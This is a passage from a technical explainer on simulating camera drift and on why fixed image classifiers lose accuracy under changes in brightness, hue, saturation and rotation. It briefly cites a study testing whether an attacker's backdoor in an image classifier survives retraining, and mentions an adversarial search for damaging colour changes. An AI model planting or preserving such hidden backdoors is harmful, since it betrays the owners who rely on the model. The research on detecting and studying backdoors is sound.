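which comes to 4% at 5 degrees and about 15% at 30 degrees. Software often fills these corners with black. A real camera that tilts shows more of the conveyor belt there, so a network that reacts to black wedges is failing on something no camera would produce. The evaluator can fill the corners with a mirror image of the nearby pixels or crop them away. Cropping out the corners of a 5-degree rotation reduces the width to 92% of the original, which makes the objects look larger once the picture is back at full size. To keep that change out of the comparison, the evaluator has to apply the same crop at every step, including the unrotated one.

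### An experiment with all four transformations

The study of hidden attacks in which a digit reader's accuracy fell from 99% to 46% uses all four transformations. Its earlier version, *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), gives practical reasons for the choice. A deployed camera's viewing angle may change over time, a new structure nearby may put its view in shadow, and its colours may shift as the hardware ages or gathers dust. The transformations are also convenient because a single number sets the size of each, which isn't true of many natural changes.

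The pictures come from two public collections, MNIST for handwritten digits and CIFAR10 for colour photographs. Li and colleagues trained a network on an untransformed half of each training set. They used the other half and the test pictures to create the drift, in up to fifteen steps. At step i, they took the original pictures and either applied an angle or hue shift of i × step size, or multiplied brightness or saturation by 1 + i × step size. The table lists the step sizes they tried on CIFAR10 and the final values reached, leaving out a control with no drift.

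| Transformation | Step sizes | Value after fifteen steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2°, 4°, 6° | 30°, 60°, 90° |
| Brightness | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | × 1.3, × 1.6, × 1.9 |
| Hue (fraction of a full turn) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 54°, 108°, 162° |
| Saturation | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | × 4, × 7, × 10 |

These ranges are wide enough to include a mount slipping by 90 degrees, which turns the camera on its side, and a saturation factor of 4, which pushes ordinary colours past both ends of the range of pixel values, as it did with the orange pixel. They suit the study's purpose. It tested whether an attacker's hidden rule survives as the owner keeps retraining the model, so the drift had to be strong enough to make retraining necessary.

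The direction of the changes is a bigger problem for anyone using the results to predict how a classifier will perform as its camera ages. All the steps are positive, so brightness and saturation only rise, but shadow and dust, which the study gives as reasons for the drift, mostly make pictures darker and paler. Simulating a fading lamp would require brightness factors below 1, which don't cause clipping, so the brightness results don't show how dimming would affect accuracy.

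The steps don't correspond to fixed periods of time. Li and colleagues assume that the owner watches the model's accuracy and updates the model once the drift reaches a set size, so each step stands for one update. Fifteen steps might take a month in one installation and ten years in another.

By default, the earlier version rotates both the digits and the CIFAR10 photographs by 2 degrees a step. The call it lists for PyTorch's rotation function doesn't set the interpolation or the fill colour, which default to nearest-neighbour and black. If the experimenters left those defaults in place, the first step barely changed the photographs, but by the fifteenth about 15% of each frame was black. The later version, *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, rotates the digits by 4 degrees a step and shifts the hue of the photographs by 0.02 of a turn. These transformations suit the pictures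 better, because the digits' black background hides the empty corners and the digits have no colour for a hue shift to change.

### Mixtures of corruptions

Many drift experiments use ready-made "corruptions" instead of the four changes above. CIFAR-10-C, for example, is a collection of CIFAR-10 test pictures with added noise, blur, fog and other damage, each at five levels of severity. The simplest way to turn it into a drift sequence is to raise a drift intensity steadily from 0 to 1 and map it to the five levels. Over 100 time steps, each level would last 20 steps, so the pictures would get worse in sudden jumps rather than gradually. Continuously Changing Corruptions, a benchmark for long drifts, uses finer levels.

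Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, get a smooth sequence by blending. They take several corrupted versions of the same picture and average them:

x_t = α_1 × (version 1) + α_2 × (version 2) + … + α_6 × (version 6)

The weights α add up to 1. They start entirely on the clean picture and then follow a random walk, so each batch has nearly the same mixture as the one before. For the colour photographs, the six corruptions are three kinds of noise and three kinds of blur, all at the highest severity. Each run has 1,000 steps of 100 pictures.

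The blend is smooth, but its severity is hard to control. If two noisy versions have independent noise of equal strength, their average has 71% as much noise as either one. The pictures therefore get cleaner midway through a transition from one kind of noise to another, even though every version in the mixture is at maximum severity. Averaging a sharp picture with a blurred one produces a sharp outline with a halo, unlike the picture from a lens that is half out of focus.

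The random walk also adds a lot of variation between runs. On corrupted digits, Gerson and colleagues report an average error of 47.9% for the network that never adapts, plus or minus 19.8 percentage points over three runs. A single run could have made its error look much lower or higher. Small batches add more noise. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 pictures has a standard error of 3 points, so a dip of a few points at one step may be chance.

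These sequences suit research on models that adapt, which need a long and varied stream of images. They are less useful for predicting how an old camera's pictures will change. The six corruptions used for the colour photographs don't include changes in brightness, hue, saturation or rotation, and a camera's main fault doesn't shift from motion blur to electrical noise over a few hundred pictures.

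Some researchers also use simulated drift to build monitoring tools. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, made artificial drift episodes from their base dataset and used them to fit a monitor that estimates the type of drift under way. Realism matters here too, because a monitor fitted to unrealistic drift may misidentify real drift.

### What editing a finished picture leaves out

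Editing a finished picture cannot change what happened before or during the camera's processing. In practice, this matters most for brightness, because cameras apply a curve, called gamma correction, that lifts dark values. A typical curve makes the finished value roughly proportional to the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. If the lamp loses half its light, finished values therefore fall to about 73% of what they were. An evaluator who multiplies finished values by 0.5 is simulating a lamp that has lost 78% of its light. Someone who reads "brightness 0.5" as "half the light" will expect the classifier to lose accuracy much sooner than it would.

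Editing a finished picture also gets the noise wrong. Light arrives as photons, and a pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. With 10,000 photons the variation is 100, or 1% of the signal. With a quarter of the light, it is 50 out of 2,500, or 2%. Darkening a finished picture reduces the signal and the noise by the same proportion, so the noise stays at 1% and the picture is less noisy than a real one taken with that much light.

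Editing an image also cannot recover detail in highlights that the camera clipped at launch. Suppose a shiny spot on a tomato was bright enough to reach 300 on a scale that stops at 255, so the camera stored it as 255. Under a lamp with 80% of the light, a camera without gamma correction would record the spot as 240 and show its texture. Darkening the stored image by the same amount turns the 255 into 204 and leaves a flat grey patch. An edit to the whole frame also cannot reproduce the uneven lighting from a dirty lamp or the new perspective from a tilted camera.

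Raw sensor data removes some of these limits. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* proposes keeping the sensor's readings and processing them with a software copy of the camera's pipeline, which includes demosaicing, white balance, colour correction, sharpening, noise reduction and gamma correction. To simulate drift, the evaluator changes a setting in that pipeline and processes the readings again. The paper calls a test picture "physically faithful" if the changed camera could have produced it from some raw reading, which editing a finished picture does not guarantee.

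The paper compares processing raw data in software with two alternatives. Editing finished pictures is quick and flexible but may produce impossible images. Collecting new pictures with different cameras guarantees realistic images, but it is expensive, and the test cases can't be changed afterwards. Processing raw data in software lets engineers create new test cases at will and can save days or weeks of photography. The software is also differentiable, which means it can calculate how a small change in each processing setting would affect the classifier's error. An engineer can use this to find the settings that most increase a particular classifier's error.

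To support such tests, the researchers released a dataset of microscope pictures and another of drone pictures. Together they contain 1,488 reference sensor measurements, 8,928 versions at varied light intensities and 17,856 finished pictures from twelve processing set-ups.

The method models the camera's processing but not its lens or sensor, and the paper lists mechanical drift among the factors it leaves out. This is a serious gap for studying an ageing camera. The method could show what happens if a firmware update changes the packing-house camera's white balance, but not the effect of dust on the window or a faded colour filter.

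Raw readings make a dimming lamp easier to imitate because they are nearly proportional to the light. The evaluator multiplies them by the share of light that remains, f, adds the missing noise and then runs the processing. The extra noise needs a variance of f(1 − f)N. With N = 10,000 and f = 0.25, scaling alone leaves a standard deviation of 25. The extra noise has a standard deviation of about 43, and because the squares of independent standard deviations add, the total is the correct value of 50. This method requires a camera that can export raw data. According to the paper, many scientific and consumer cameras can, but an operator who has saved only finished pictures can't recover the raw readings later.

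### Equal steps and equal severity

A classifier might lose 5 points of accuracy after a 10-degree rotation and 2 points after a 10% fall in brightness. We can't conclude from this that rotation is the greater danger, because degrees of rotation and percentage changes in brightness have no common scale.

Equal steps may not be equally severe, even within one transformation. In Li and colleagues' schedule for brightness, a step of 0.06 raises the factor by 6% at the start (from 1.00 to 1.06) and by 3.3% at the end (from 1.84 to 1.90). For saturation, a step of 0.6 is a 60% increase at first and under 7% at the end. The study defines its drift as "even", meaning that the distance between successive distributions stays constant, but adding a fixed amount to a factor doesn't keep that distance constant. Multiplying by a fixed ratio, as in θ_t = 1.06^t, at least keeps the percentage change constant.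 Li and colleagues say that the meaning of a step size depends on the transformation and that they do not aim to compare transformation types.

Geometric changes have a natural common scale, which is the average distance, in pixels, that they move the points of the picture. Minar, Oh and colleagues (2026) used this scale in *SNF-Bench*, a test of AI-generated videos that are supposed to look like the work of a fixed camera, to set the severity of the artificial shifts, rotations and zooms they added to clips. They found that matching the original parameters instead, such as one degree of rotation to one pixel of shift, would have made severities differ by more than a factor of ten.

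For a rotation by φ, a point at distance r from the centre moves by

2 × r × sin(φ/2)

The videos generated from text in the study are 832 by 480 pixels, so the average point in a frame lies about 256 pixels from the centre. One degree of rotation moves that point by about 4.5 pixels, so the matching sideways shift is the same distance. In a CIFAR10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, one degree moves the average point by only 0.2 pixels.

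A shift and a rotation that move points by the same average distance can still have different effects, because a shift moves every point equally while a rotation leaves the centre still and moves the corners most. One of Minar and colleagues' measures of background drift had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the severity of shifts, but only 0.70 with the severity of rotations. A classifier may also respond differently to the two, depending on whether the object it has to recognise is in the middle of the frame.

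A change in brightness moves no points, so matching it to a rotation requires a different measure. One option is the average change in pixel values, which is easy to calculate. If a picture's average pixel value is 120, a brightness factor of 0.9 changes it by 12 units, and the evaluator can look for the rotation angle that produces the same average change. But that angle depends on the picture. Rotating a photograph of a blank wall changes almost nothing, while rotating a barcode by one degree changes many pixels. This measure also weights all changes in pixel values equally, even though some networks normalise brightness first and would barely be affected by the loss of 12 units.

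Another option is to choose ranges that each lower a reference classifier's accuracy by the same amount, say 10 points. This helps show whether a different classifier has different weaknesses. It cannot show which change is worse for the reference classifier, because the evaluator has made those losses equal.

An operator deciding what to fix first should compare changes that build up over the same period. In the packing house, at the rates of LED ageing and dirt assumed earlier, about 83% of the original light remains after two years. With automatic exposure off and the typical gamma curve, pixel values in the finished image fall to about 92% of their original level. If measurements at the site show that the mount slips by 1.5 degrees a year, the operator should compare a brightness factor of 0.92 with a rotation of 3 degrees. The slip must be estimated well, because doubling the estimate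 would double the angle used in the test.

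## Why a fixed network makes more errors as its images drift

After two years, the packing-house camera's pictures may be at 92% of their original brightness and 3 degrees off level. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on how the classifier responds to the changed pixel values. A neural network calculates a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. In a fixed classifier, every weight and constant in that calculation was set during training and doesn't adjust to the drift, so a change in the pixels changes the scores.

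### From pixels to scores

Most systems first normalise the picture by subtracting a fixed average from each colour and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. For ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) uses averages of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel with exactly those values becomes 0 in all three colours. If the picture becomes 20% darker, the same pixel becomes about −0.4, because the constants still match the brighter pictures. The droplet sorter's software avoided this problem by normalising each image separately.

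Next, the network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and calculates a weighted sum at every position. Some early filters detect edges by comparing neighbouring points, while others compare colours, for example by subtracting green from red. The table shows how the four kinds of drift change the orange pixel from the half-ripe tomato, which starts with red 200, green 120 and blue 60.

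| Change | Grey value | Red minus green | Nearby edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 80 | As in training |
| Brightness × 0.8 | 110 | 64 | 20% weaker |
| Hue + 30° | 178 | 10 | Stronger, weaker or gone, depending on the colours |
| Saturation × 0.5 (blend with grey) | 137 | 40 | Colour edges halved, light–dark edges unchanged |
| Rotation by 10° | 137 | 80 | Same strength, turned by 10° |

The network then adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each filter's output and usually sets negative results to zero. These steps can make a small change proportionally larger. Ignoring normalisation, a red-minus-green filter with a bias of −50 outputs 30 for the original pixel. A 20% fall in brightness cuts that to 14, and the changes in hue and saturation each cut it to zero.

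Later layers combine these outputs into features for textures, parts and whole objects, and the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. A change in colour can affect every layer. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies that found highly colour-selective features at every depth of a network.

### Stored averages that no longer fit

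Many networks normalise again between layers. In batch normalisation, the network stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ that each feature had over the training pictures. After deployment it converts each value z of that feature to

(z − μ) / σ

For images like those in training, the normalised values have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and the following layers depend on that. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and a dimmer lamp reduces them to 6 and 2.4. The normalised values now average −1. If they follow a bell curve and the next step sets negative values to zero, the share that stays positive falls from 50% to about 5%. Later layers then receive very little of the feature, although it still varies from one tomato to the next.

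Schneider and colleagues measured how much of a network's lost accuracy comes from this mismatch. They used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five severities each. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, classified 39.2% of the damaged pictures correctly. When the researchers replaced the stored means and deviations with ones calculated on the damaged pictures, without changing the trained weights, accuracy rose to 50.7%. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on undamaged pictures, so the correction recovered roughly a third of the lost accuracy. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reached 48.7% with a similar correction that needs as few as 32 pictures. Both corrections are forms of test-time adaptation, which a fixed classifier does not use.

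The mismatch affects some networks more than others. The correction did not improve a larger network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Schneider and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation and its stored statistics. These made fewer errors than the uncorrected network but clearly more than the corrected one. Much of ImageNet-C consists of noise, blur and weather, so the one-third figure may not apply to a slowly dimming lamp.

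### When a prediction flips

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Take a classifier with one layer and two classes, healthy and damaged. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and adds a bias:

m = w · x + b

Here x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. The classifier accepts the tomato if m is positive, so for a healthy tomato, m is the margin. If w · x = 2 and b = −1.5, the margin is 0.5. A brightness factor a multiplies every pixel value but leaves the bias alone:

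m = 2a − 1.5

The margin reaches zero at a = 0.75, and the classifier rejects the tomato in any darker picture. With the typical gamma curve, finished pixel values fall to 75% of their original level when the lamp has lost about 47% of its light.

A damaged tomato with w · x = 1 has a margin of 1.5 − a, which grows as the picture darkens. Dimming therefore makes this classifier reject more healthy fruit without accepting more damaged fruit. Brightening has the opposite effect, and the damaged tomato passes as healthy once a exceeds 1.5.

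The bias causes these flips. If b were zero, brightness would scale the margin but never change its sign. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) prove in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* that deep networks without biases or batch normalisation also predict the same class when the input is multiplied by any positive number. The proof applies to the numbers that enter the first layer, so if the system first subtracts a fixed average from each picture, that subtraction acts as a bias and a dimming lamp can still flip predictions.

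Tomatoes differ, so the network's predictions for them flip at different brightness levels. Suppose w · x follows a bell curve across healthy tomatoes, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the bias is still −1.5.

| Brightness factor | Average margin | Healthy tomatoes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 98.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 95.7% |
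| 0.6 | 0.3 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 6.7% |

The average margin shrinks by the same amount at each step, but accuracy hardly changes at first and then falls sharply. At a factor of 0.8, the average margin is 40% smaller than it was at the start, while accuracy is about one point lower. An operator can't tell from a year of steady accuracy alone whether the next year will be as good.

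Accuracy stays flat at first only because nearly all the tomatoes started well clear of zero. If the standard deviation were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the classifier would start at 93.3% and drop to 87.0% by the time the factor reached 0.8. On a hard task, where many pictures are close to the boundary between classes, accuracy can fall from the first month.

### How fast a margin can shrink

For a network with many layers, no simple formula gives the flipping point, but calculus limits how fast a margin can change:

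|dm/dt| ≤ ‖∇ₓm‖ · ‖dx/dt‖

The gradient ∇ₓm lists how much a small change in each pixel would change the margin, and dx/dt lists how fast each pixel is changing. The double bars give the length of each list, treated as an arrow. The true rate is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it reaches the limit only when the picture drifts in exactly the direction to which the margin is most sensitive.

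Drift rarely points in that direction. In the one-layer example, the gradient is w. Suppose w has length 1, x has length 20, and pixel values fall by 4% of their original level each year, as they roughly do in the packing house. The margin can then shrink by at most 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 a year, so a margin of 0.5 guarantees a correct answer for only seven and a half months. Since w·x is 2, the margin actually shrinks by 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 a year and lasts more than six years. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture drifts, so a guarantee for a whole deployment has to use the largest gradient that occurs along the way.

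Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, proves a related result that keeps track of direction. Let r(t) be the expected loss at time t, where loss is a penalty that grows as the model's score for the correct answer gets worse. Over a deployment of length T, the theorem limits how much r varies around its own average:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T / π²) × ∫₀ᵀ E‖J_f(X_t) Ẋ_t‖² dt

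X_t is the input at time t, and Ẋ_t is its rate of change. The Jacobian, J_f, lists how much each of the model's scores responds to each input value, and E means the average over inputs. The product J_f(X_t) Ẋ_t is the rate at which drift changes the scores. Inputs can drift far without harm if the scores are insensitive to changes in the direction of the drift.

The proof has two steps. A standard inequality shows that r can vary much over time only if its rate of change is large, and the chain rule then ties that rate to the movement of the scores. This requires three assumptions:

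- The inputs move continuously, with finite average squared speed. That excludes a forklift hitting the mount or someone replacing the lamp.
- The chain rule holds for the expected loss along the path.
- The loss changes at most β times as fast as the scores do.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. It holds if the loss depends on the input only through the scores, as it does for one tomato whose label never changes. It can fail if the probability of each label varies along the path, because the expected loss can then change even when the scores don't.

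Landers tested that case with 400 simulated runs in which the label probabilities varied with the input. Training had made the models almost insensitive to the drift, so the bound on variation was very low, and the actual variation exceeded it in all 400 runs. A version of the theorem with an extra term for the changing label probabilities held in every run. In a separate simulation where each example kept its label while one input drifted, the original bound held, but Landers describes it as numerically loose.

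The theorem also limits how much the loss varies, which is different from accuracy, since a classifier that is equally bad every month has no variation. In Landers' experiment with a real array of gas sensors, whose readings drifted over three years, training a model to be less sensitive in every direction gave the steadiest loss but an accuracy of only 50.3%, against 57.6% for ordinary training. Reducing sensitivity only along four directions of drift, estimated before deployment, raised accuracy to 68.0%, while four random directions gave 57.4%. This is good evidence that the direction of drift matters. But none of the experiments uses images, and the numerical bound is too loose for an operator to predict when a camera's classifier will fail.

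### Why a shift is easier than a rotation

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so if the mount slides and the tomato appears 10 pixels further to the right, the filter outputs also move 10 pixels to the right but otherwise stay the same. This property is called equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. Many networks then average each feature over all positions before calculating the class scores, which removes most of the effect of the shift. Some effect remains because objects can leave the frame and most networks reduce the picture's resolution in steps larger than one pixel.

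The network has no such protection against rotation, because it doesn't turn its filters along with the picture. A simple filter that measures change from left to right responds at full strength to a vertical edge. When the edge turns by φ degrees, that response falls to cos φ of full strength, and the response of the matching up-down filter rises from zero to sin φ. At 3 degrees these are 99.9% and 5%, so the early filters' outputs barely change. At 30 degrees they are 87% and 50%. Later filters, which combine parts in a particular arrangement, then receive a pattern that may not have occurred in training.

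Networks can learn some tolerance to rotation from their training data. Lengyel and colleagues cite work that found rotated copies of the same filters in a trained ImageNet network. Designers can also build rotated copies into a network, but the original method covers only 90-degree turns, so it doesn't help when a camera mount has slipped by 3 degrees. Complete tolerance isn't always desirable, since a digit reader that ignored rotation couldn't tell a 6 from a 9.

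### How much a classifier relies on colour

The same hue shift can greatly reduce one classifier's accuracy and hardly affect another's. Lengyel and colleagues trained standard networks on several public image collections and tested them on copies with hue shifts from −180° to 180°. The post-shift figures are averages over that whole range, which includes far stronger changes than an ageing lamp would cause.

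| Collection | Original pictures | Hue-shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 66.8% | 13.4% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 76.5% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet (general photographs) | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 93.7% | 85.3% |

Flower species often differ in colour, so a network learns to rely on colour to tell them apart. This reliance also varies between classes in one collection. Lengyel and colleagues point out that monkshood has a characteristic purple-blue that separates it from snapdragon, while other flowers come in several colours. Colour matters least for recognising digits. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, searched for the most damaging hue shift for each picture, which lowered one network's accuracy by 18.2 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.1 on photographs of house numbers.

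Augmentation can remove most of the loss when shape alone is enough to identify the object. With random colour changes in training, the flower network scored 68.8% on the original pictures and 68.4% on the shifted ones. But the packing-house classifier can't learn to ignore hue, because hue distinguishes ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Lengyel and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the network had to identify both a digit and its colour (red, green or blue). A standard network got 71.6% right, while one given only grey pictures got 24.2%.

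Building hue shifts into the filters is a compromise between relying on colour and discarding it. Lengyel and colleagues' network uses three copies of each filter, 120° apart on the colour wheel, and its accuracy on flowers peaks at shifts of −120°, 0° and 120°. A lamp that yellows slightly produces a shift between those peaks, where accuracy is lower. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends the idea to saturation and, on six image collections, reports fewer errors under colour shift than the earlier design.

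### Unused information and lost information

Some errors happen because the network fails to use information that the image still contains. When Geng and colleagues multiplied the input values of ImageNet images by 0.05, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% to 21.8%, while a version without biases stayed at 73.8%. The scaling had therefore preserved the information needed for the correct answers, but the ordinary network had not learned to use such small values. Training ordinary networks on scaled copies made them roughly as accurate as the bias-free ones for factors between 0.25 and 0.01.

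The experiment must have kept the scaled values unrounded, because the bias-free network scored the same even at a factor of 0.0001. At that factor, rounding to whole numbers from 0 to 255 would make every picture black. A real camera does round, so at 5% of the original brightness an ordinary picture file has only 14 levels per colour.

After clipping, even a larger or better-trained network may not help. Suppose healthy skin has a value of 230 and a bruise has a value of 200. At a brightness factor of 1.3 they should become 299 and 260, but the camera records both as 255. If that difference was the only sign of the bruise, the damaged tomato and a healthy one now produce identical pictures. Any classifier must give them the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A shorter exposure or a dimmer lamp can prevent the clipping.

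An evaluator can train a second network on labelled drifted images to check whether drift removed the information needed to classify them or the original network fails to use it. If the second network does well, the information is still there. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the second network may also have missed information that a better one would find.

### Two mild changes at once

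Two small changes can together cause an error that neither would cause alone. If an image of a tomato has a margin of 0.5, and a dimmer lamp and a tilted mount each reduce it by 0.3, either change alone leaves the prediction correct. Both together reduce the margin to −0.1, so the prediction is wrong.

The same thing happens across many pictures. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and each of two changes lowers every margin by 0.6. Accuracy starts at 99.9%. Either change alone lowers it to 96.4%, a loss of about 3.5 points, so the separate losses add up to about 7 points. Both changes together lower it to 72.6%, a loss of about 27 points, because the first change moves many margins close enough to zero for the second to push them below it.

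Hsiung and colleagues measured this kind of effect on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1% on unaltered images. They allowed any hue shift, saturation factors from 0.7 to 1.3, and rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

| Change | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 25.2 |
| Saturation | 72.5% | 3.6 |
| Rotation | 68.2% | 7.9 |
| Sum of the three separate losses | – | 36.7 |
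| All three together | 33.4% | 42.7 |

The combination lowered accuracy by 6 points more than the sum of the separate drops. However, this was an attack, in which a search program selected the most harmful values for each picture and the most harmful order in which to apply them. A drifting camera changes all its pictures in much the same way, and those changes aren't selected to cause errors, so the excess may be quite different.

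Two changes together can also cause fewer errors than the sum of their separate effects. They may push the margin in opposite directions, or one may already have caused most of the errors that the other would cause. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) reports an overlap of this kind in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images. When both the lighting and the camera's viewpoint had been altered, restoring only the lighting reduced the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, restoring only the viewpoint reduced it by 0.19, and restoring both reduced it by 0.86. In another robot model, the effects mostly added up. If the packing-house classifier behaved like OpenVLA, an operator with a dim lamp and a tilted camera could replace the lamp, see almost no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the lamp had not been a problem.

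## How much accuracy each kind of change costs

An operator with a dim lamp and a tilted camera needs to know how much each fault lowers accuracy by itself. A response curve shows this by plotting a fixed classifier's accuracy against one drift parameter while everything else in the pictures stays the same. Researchers have published useful curves for brightness and rotation. They mostly report hue results as averages over the whole colour wheel, and there is little evidence on saturation.

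### Brightness

Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BayesTTA*, measured accuracy at seven light intensities using CIFAR10-Light, their altered version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They split each photograph into wave patterns with a Fourier transform and multiplied the strength of those patterns by a factor between 0.25 and 1.75. If the same factor applies to every pattern, this multiplies every pixel value by that factor, as a brightness adjustment does.

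The classifiers were two versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and outputs the class whose phrase fits best. CLIP is a fixed classifier when its weights are unchanged, although it was not trained specifically on CIFAR-10. One version processes the picture with a ResNet-50, and the other uses ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the picture into square patches.

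| Light intensity | CLIP-ResNet-50 | CLIP-ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52.53% | 83.92% |
| 0.50 | 65.67% | 88.97% |
| 0.75 | 69.46% | 89.81% |
| 1.00 (original) | 68.83% | 89.21% |
| 1.25 | 63.56% | 87.42% |
| 1.50 | 55.13% | 83.33% |
| 1.75 | 47.33% | 77.25% |

Both versions score highest at an intensity of 0.75 rather than at the original brightness of 1.00. For the ResNet-50 version, this is probably due to the particular wording used for each class. When Cui and colleagues used 80 phrasings per class instead of one, that version scored 72.45% at 1.00 and 72.11% at 0.75. Either way, accuracy hardly changes between the two intensities.

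Brightening lowers accuracy more than darkening does. Raising the intensity by a quarter lowers the ResNet-50 version's accuracy by 5.3 points, while halving the intensity lowers it by only 3.2. The same changes lower the ViT version's accuracy by 1.8 and 0.2 points.

Clipping probably explains part of the difference, but a colour-overlay experiment suggests it isn't the only cause. In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) blended 50,000 ImageNet photographs with uniform colours at a transparency setting of 0.4. Blending with black or white shrinks the differences between pixel values equally and pushes no value out of range, yet white caused more errors in all six networks they tested. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.83% to 82.65% with black and 79.44% with white. The accuracy of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 71.59% to 64.04% with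 black and 52.35% with white.

These starting scores look too high. ResNet-50 normally gets about 76% on ImageNet, so the sample may have included pictures from its training set. If it did, accuracy would drop more on new pictures, because networks usually classify their training pictures with larger margins.

Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021) reported the steep fall on the bright side in *AQuA*. They distorted ImageNet photographs and found that accuracy fell from about 90% as the images became either darker or brighter, with a "precipitous drop" above a brightness index of 1.25. Four other classifiers showed similar trends. They don't state the end-point accuracies, and the 90% is probably a top-5 score, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring ones. Their result therefore supports the lopsided shape of the curve but not a particular number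 of points lost.

Paul and colleagues also found that accuracy fell almost in proportion to the amount of motion blur or poor focus, starting from the slightest amounts. A camera that compensates for a fading lamp with longer exposures may therefore replace dimming, which the classifier tolerates well, with motion blur, which it tolerates badly.

Both CLIP curves are nearly flat around the packing house's two-year brightness factor of 0.92, so if the tomato classifier behaved like CLIP, dimming alone would barely reduce its accuracy. A replacement lamp much brighter than the original could reduce accuracy more. With the typical gamma curve, 63% more light raises pixel values by a quarter.

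### Hue

Averaged over the whole colour wheel, hue shifts lowered accuracy less for Lengyel and colleagues' remaining networks than for the flower network, which relied on colour, but more than for the CIFAR-10 network. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 that identified cat and dog breeds in the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection dropped from 69.9% to 37.6%. Accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 51.1% on Caltech-101, which contains everyday objects, and from 83.8% to 67.6% on STL-10, which has only ten broad classes.

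Besides colour, these tasks differ in their number of classes. Lengyel and colleagues used the same ResNet-44 design for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Hue shifts lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24.3 points on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 71.3% to 47.0%. With more classes, each image has more similar alternatives, so a smaller change in the scores can flip a prediction.

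Accuracy averaged over the whole colour wheel is a poor guide to the effect of a lamp whose tint has shifted by a few degrees. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' colour-photograph network fell from 92% to 74% after fifteen steps totalling 108°, still a far larger hue shift than an ageing lamp would cause. On the plotted curve for flowers, accuracy drops quickly as soon as the hue moves, so a shape-based task probably tolerates small shifts better than a colour-based one.

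Hu and Shi's coloured sheets act more like a yellowed cover, because they also tint white and grey surfaces. The table gives accuracy for three of their networks.

| Overlay | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Mid-grey | 81.9% | 74.9% | 60.6% |
| Dark yellow | 75.2% | 71.8% | 42.1% |
| Bright yellow | 63.8% | 68.1% | 23.4% |
| Green | 51.7% | 66.4% | 11.6% |
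| Magenta | 49.3% | 67.3% | 12.1% |

The grey sheet lowers contrast without adding a tint, so the extra accuracy lost under the dark yellow sheet is a rough estimate of the tint's effect. That extra loss is about 7 points for ResNet-50 and 3 for GoogLeNet. But this is a strong tint. If 0.4 is the sheet's share of the blend, a white label would have RGB values of (204, 204, 153), which is visibly yellow. Most LEDs shift much less, though a plastic cover left in the sun might yellow that much.

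Hu and Shi rank the ResNet design first for robustness, but under a magenta tint ResNet-50 lost 36.6 points of accuracy while GoogLeNet lost only 8.6, which left ResNet-50 less accurate than GoogLeNet. An operator who expects the tint to change would do better to compare models by these losses than by their starting accuracy.

### Saturation

Few experiments vary saturation by itself. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), for example, treats hue separately but combines saturation with brightness, so its results don't show the effect of either one alone. The best evidence comes from greyscale pictures, the extreme case of a camera's colours fading.

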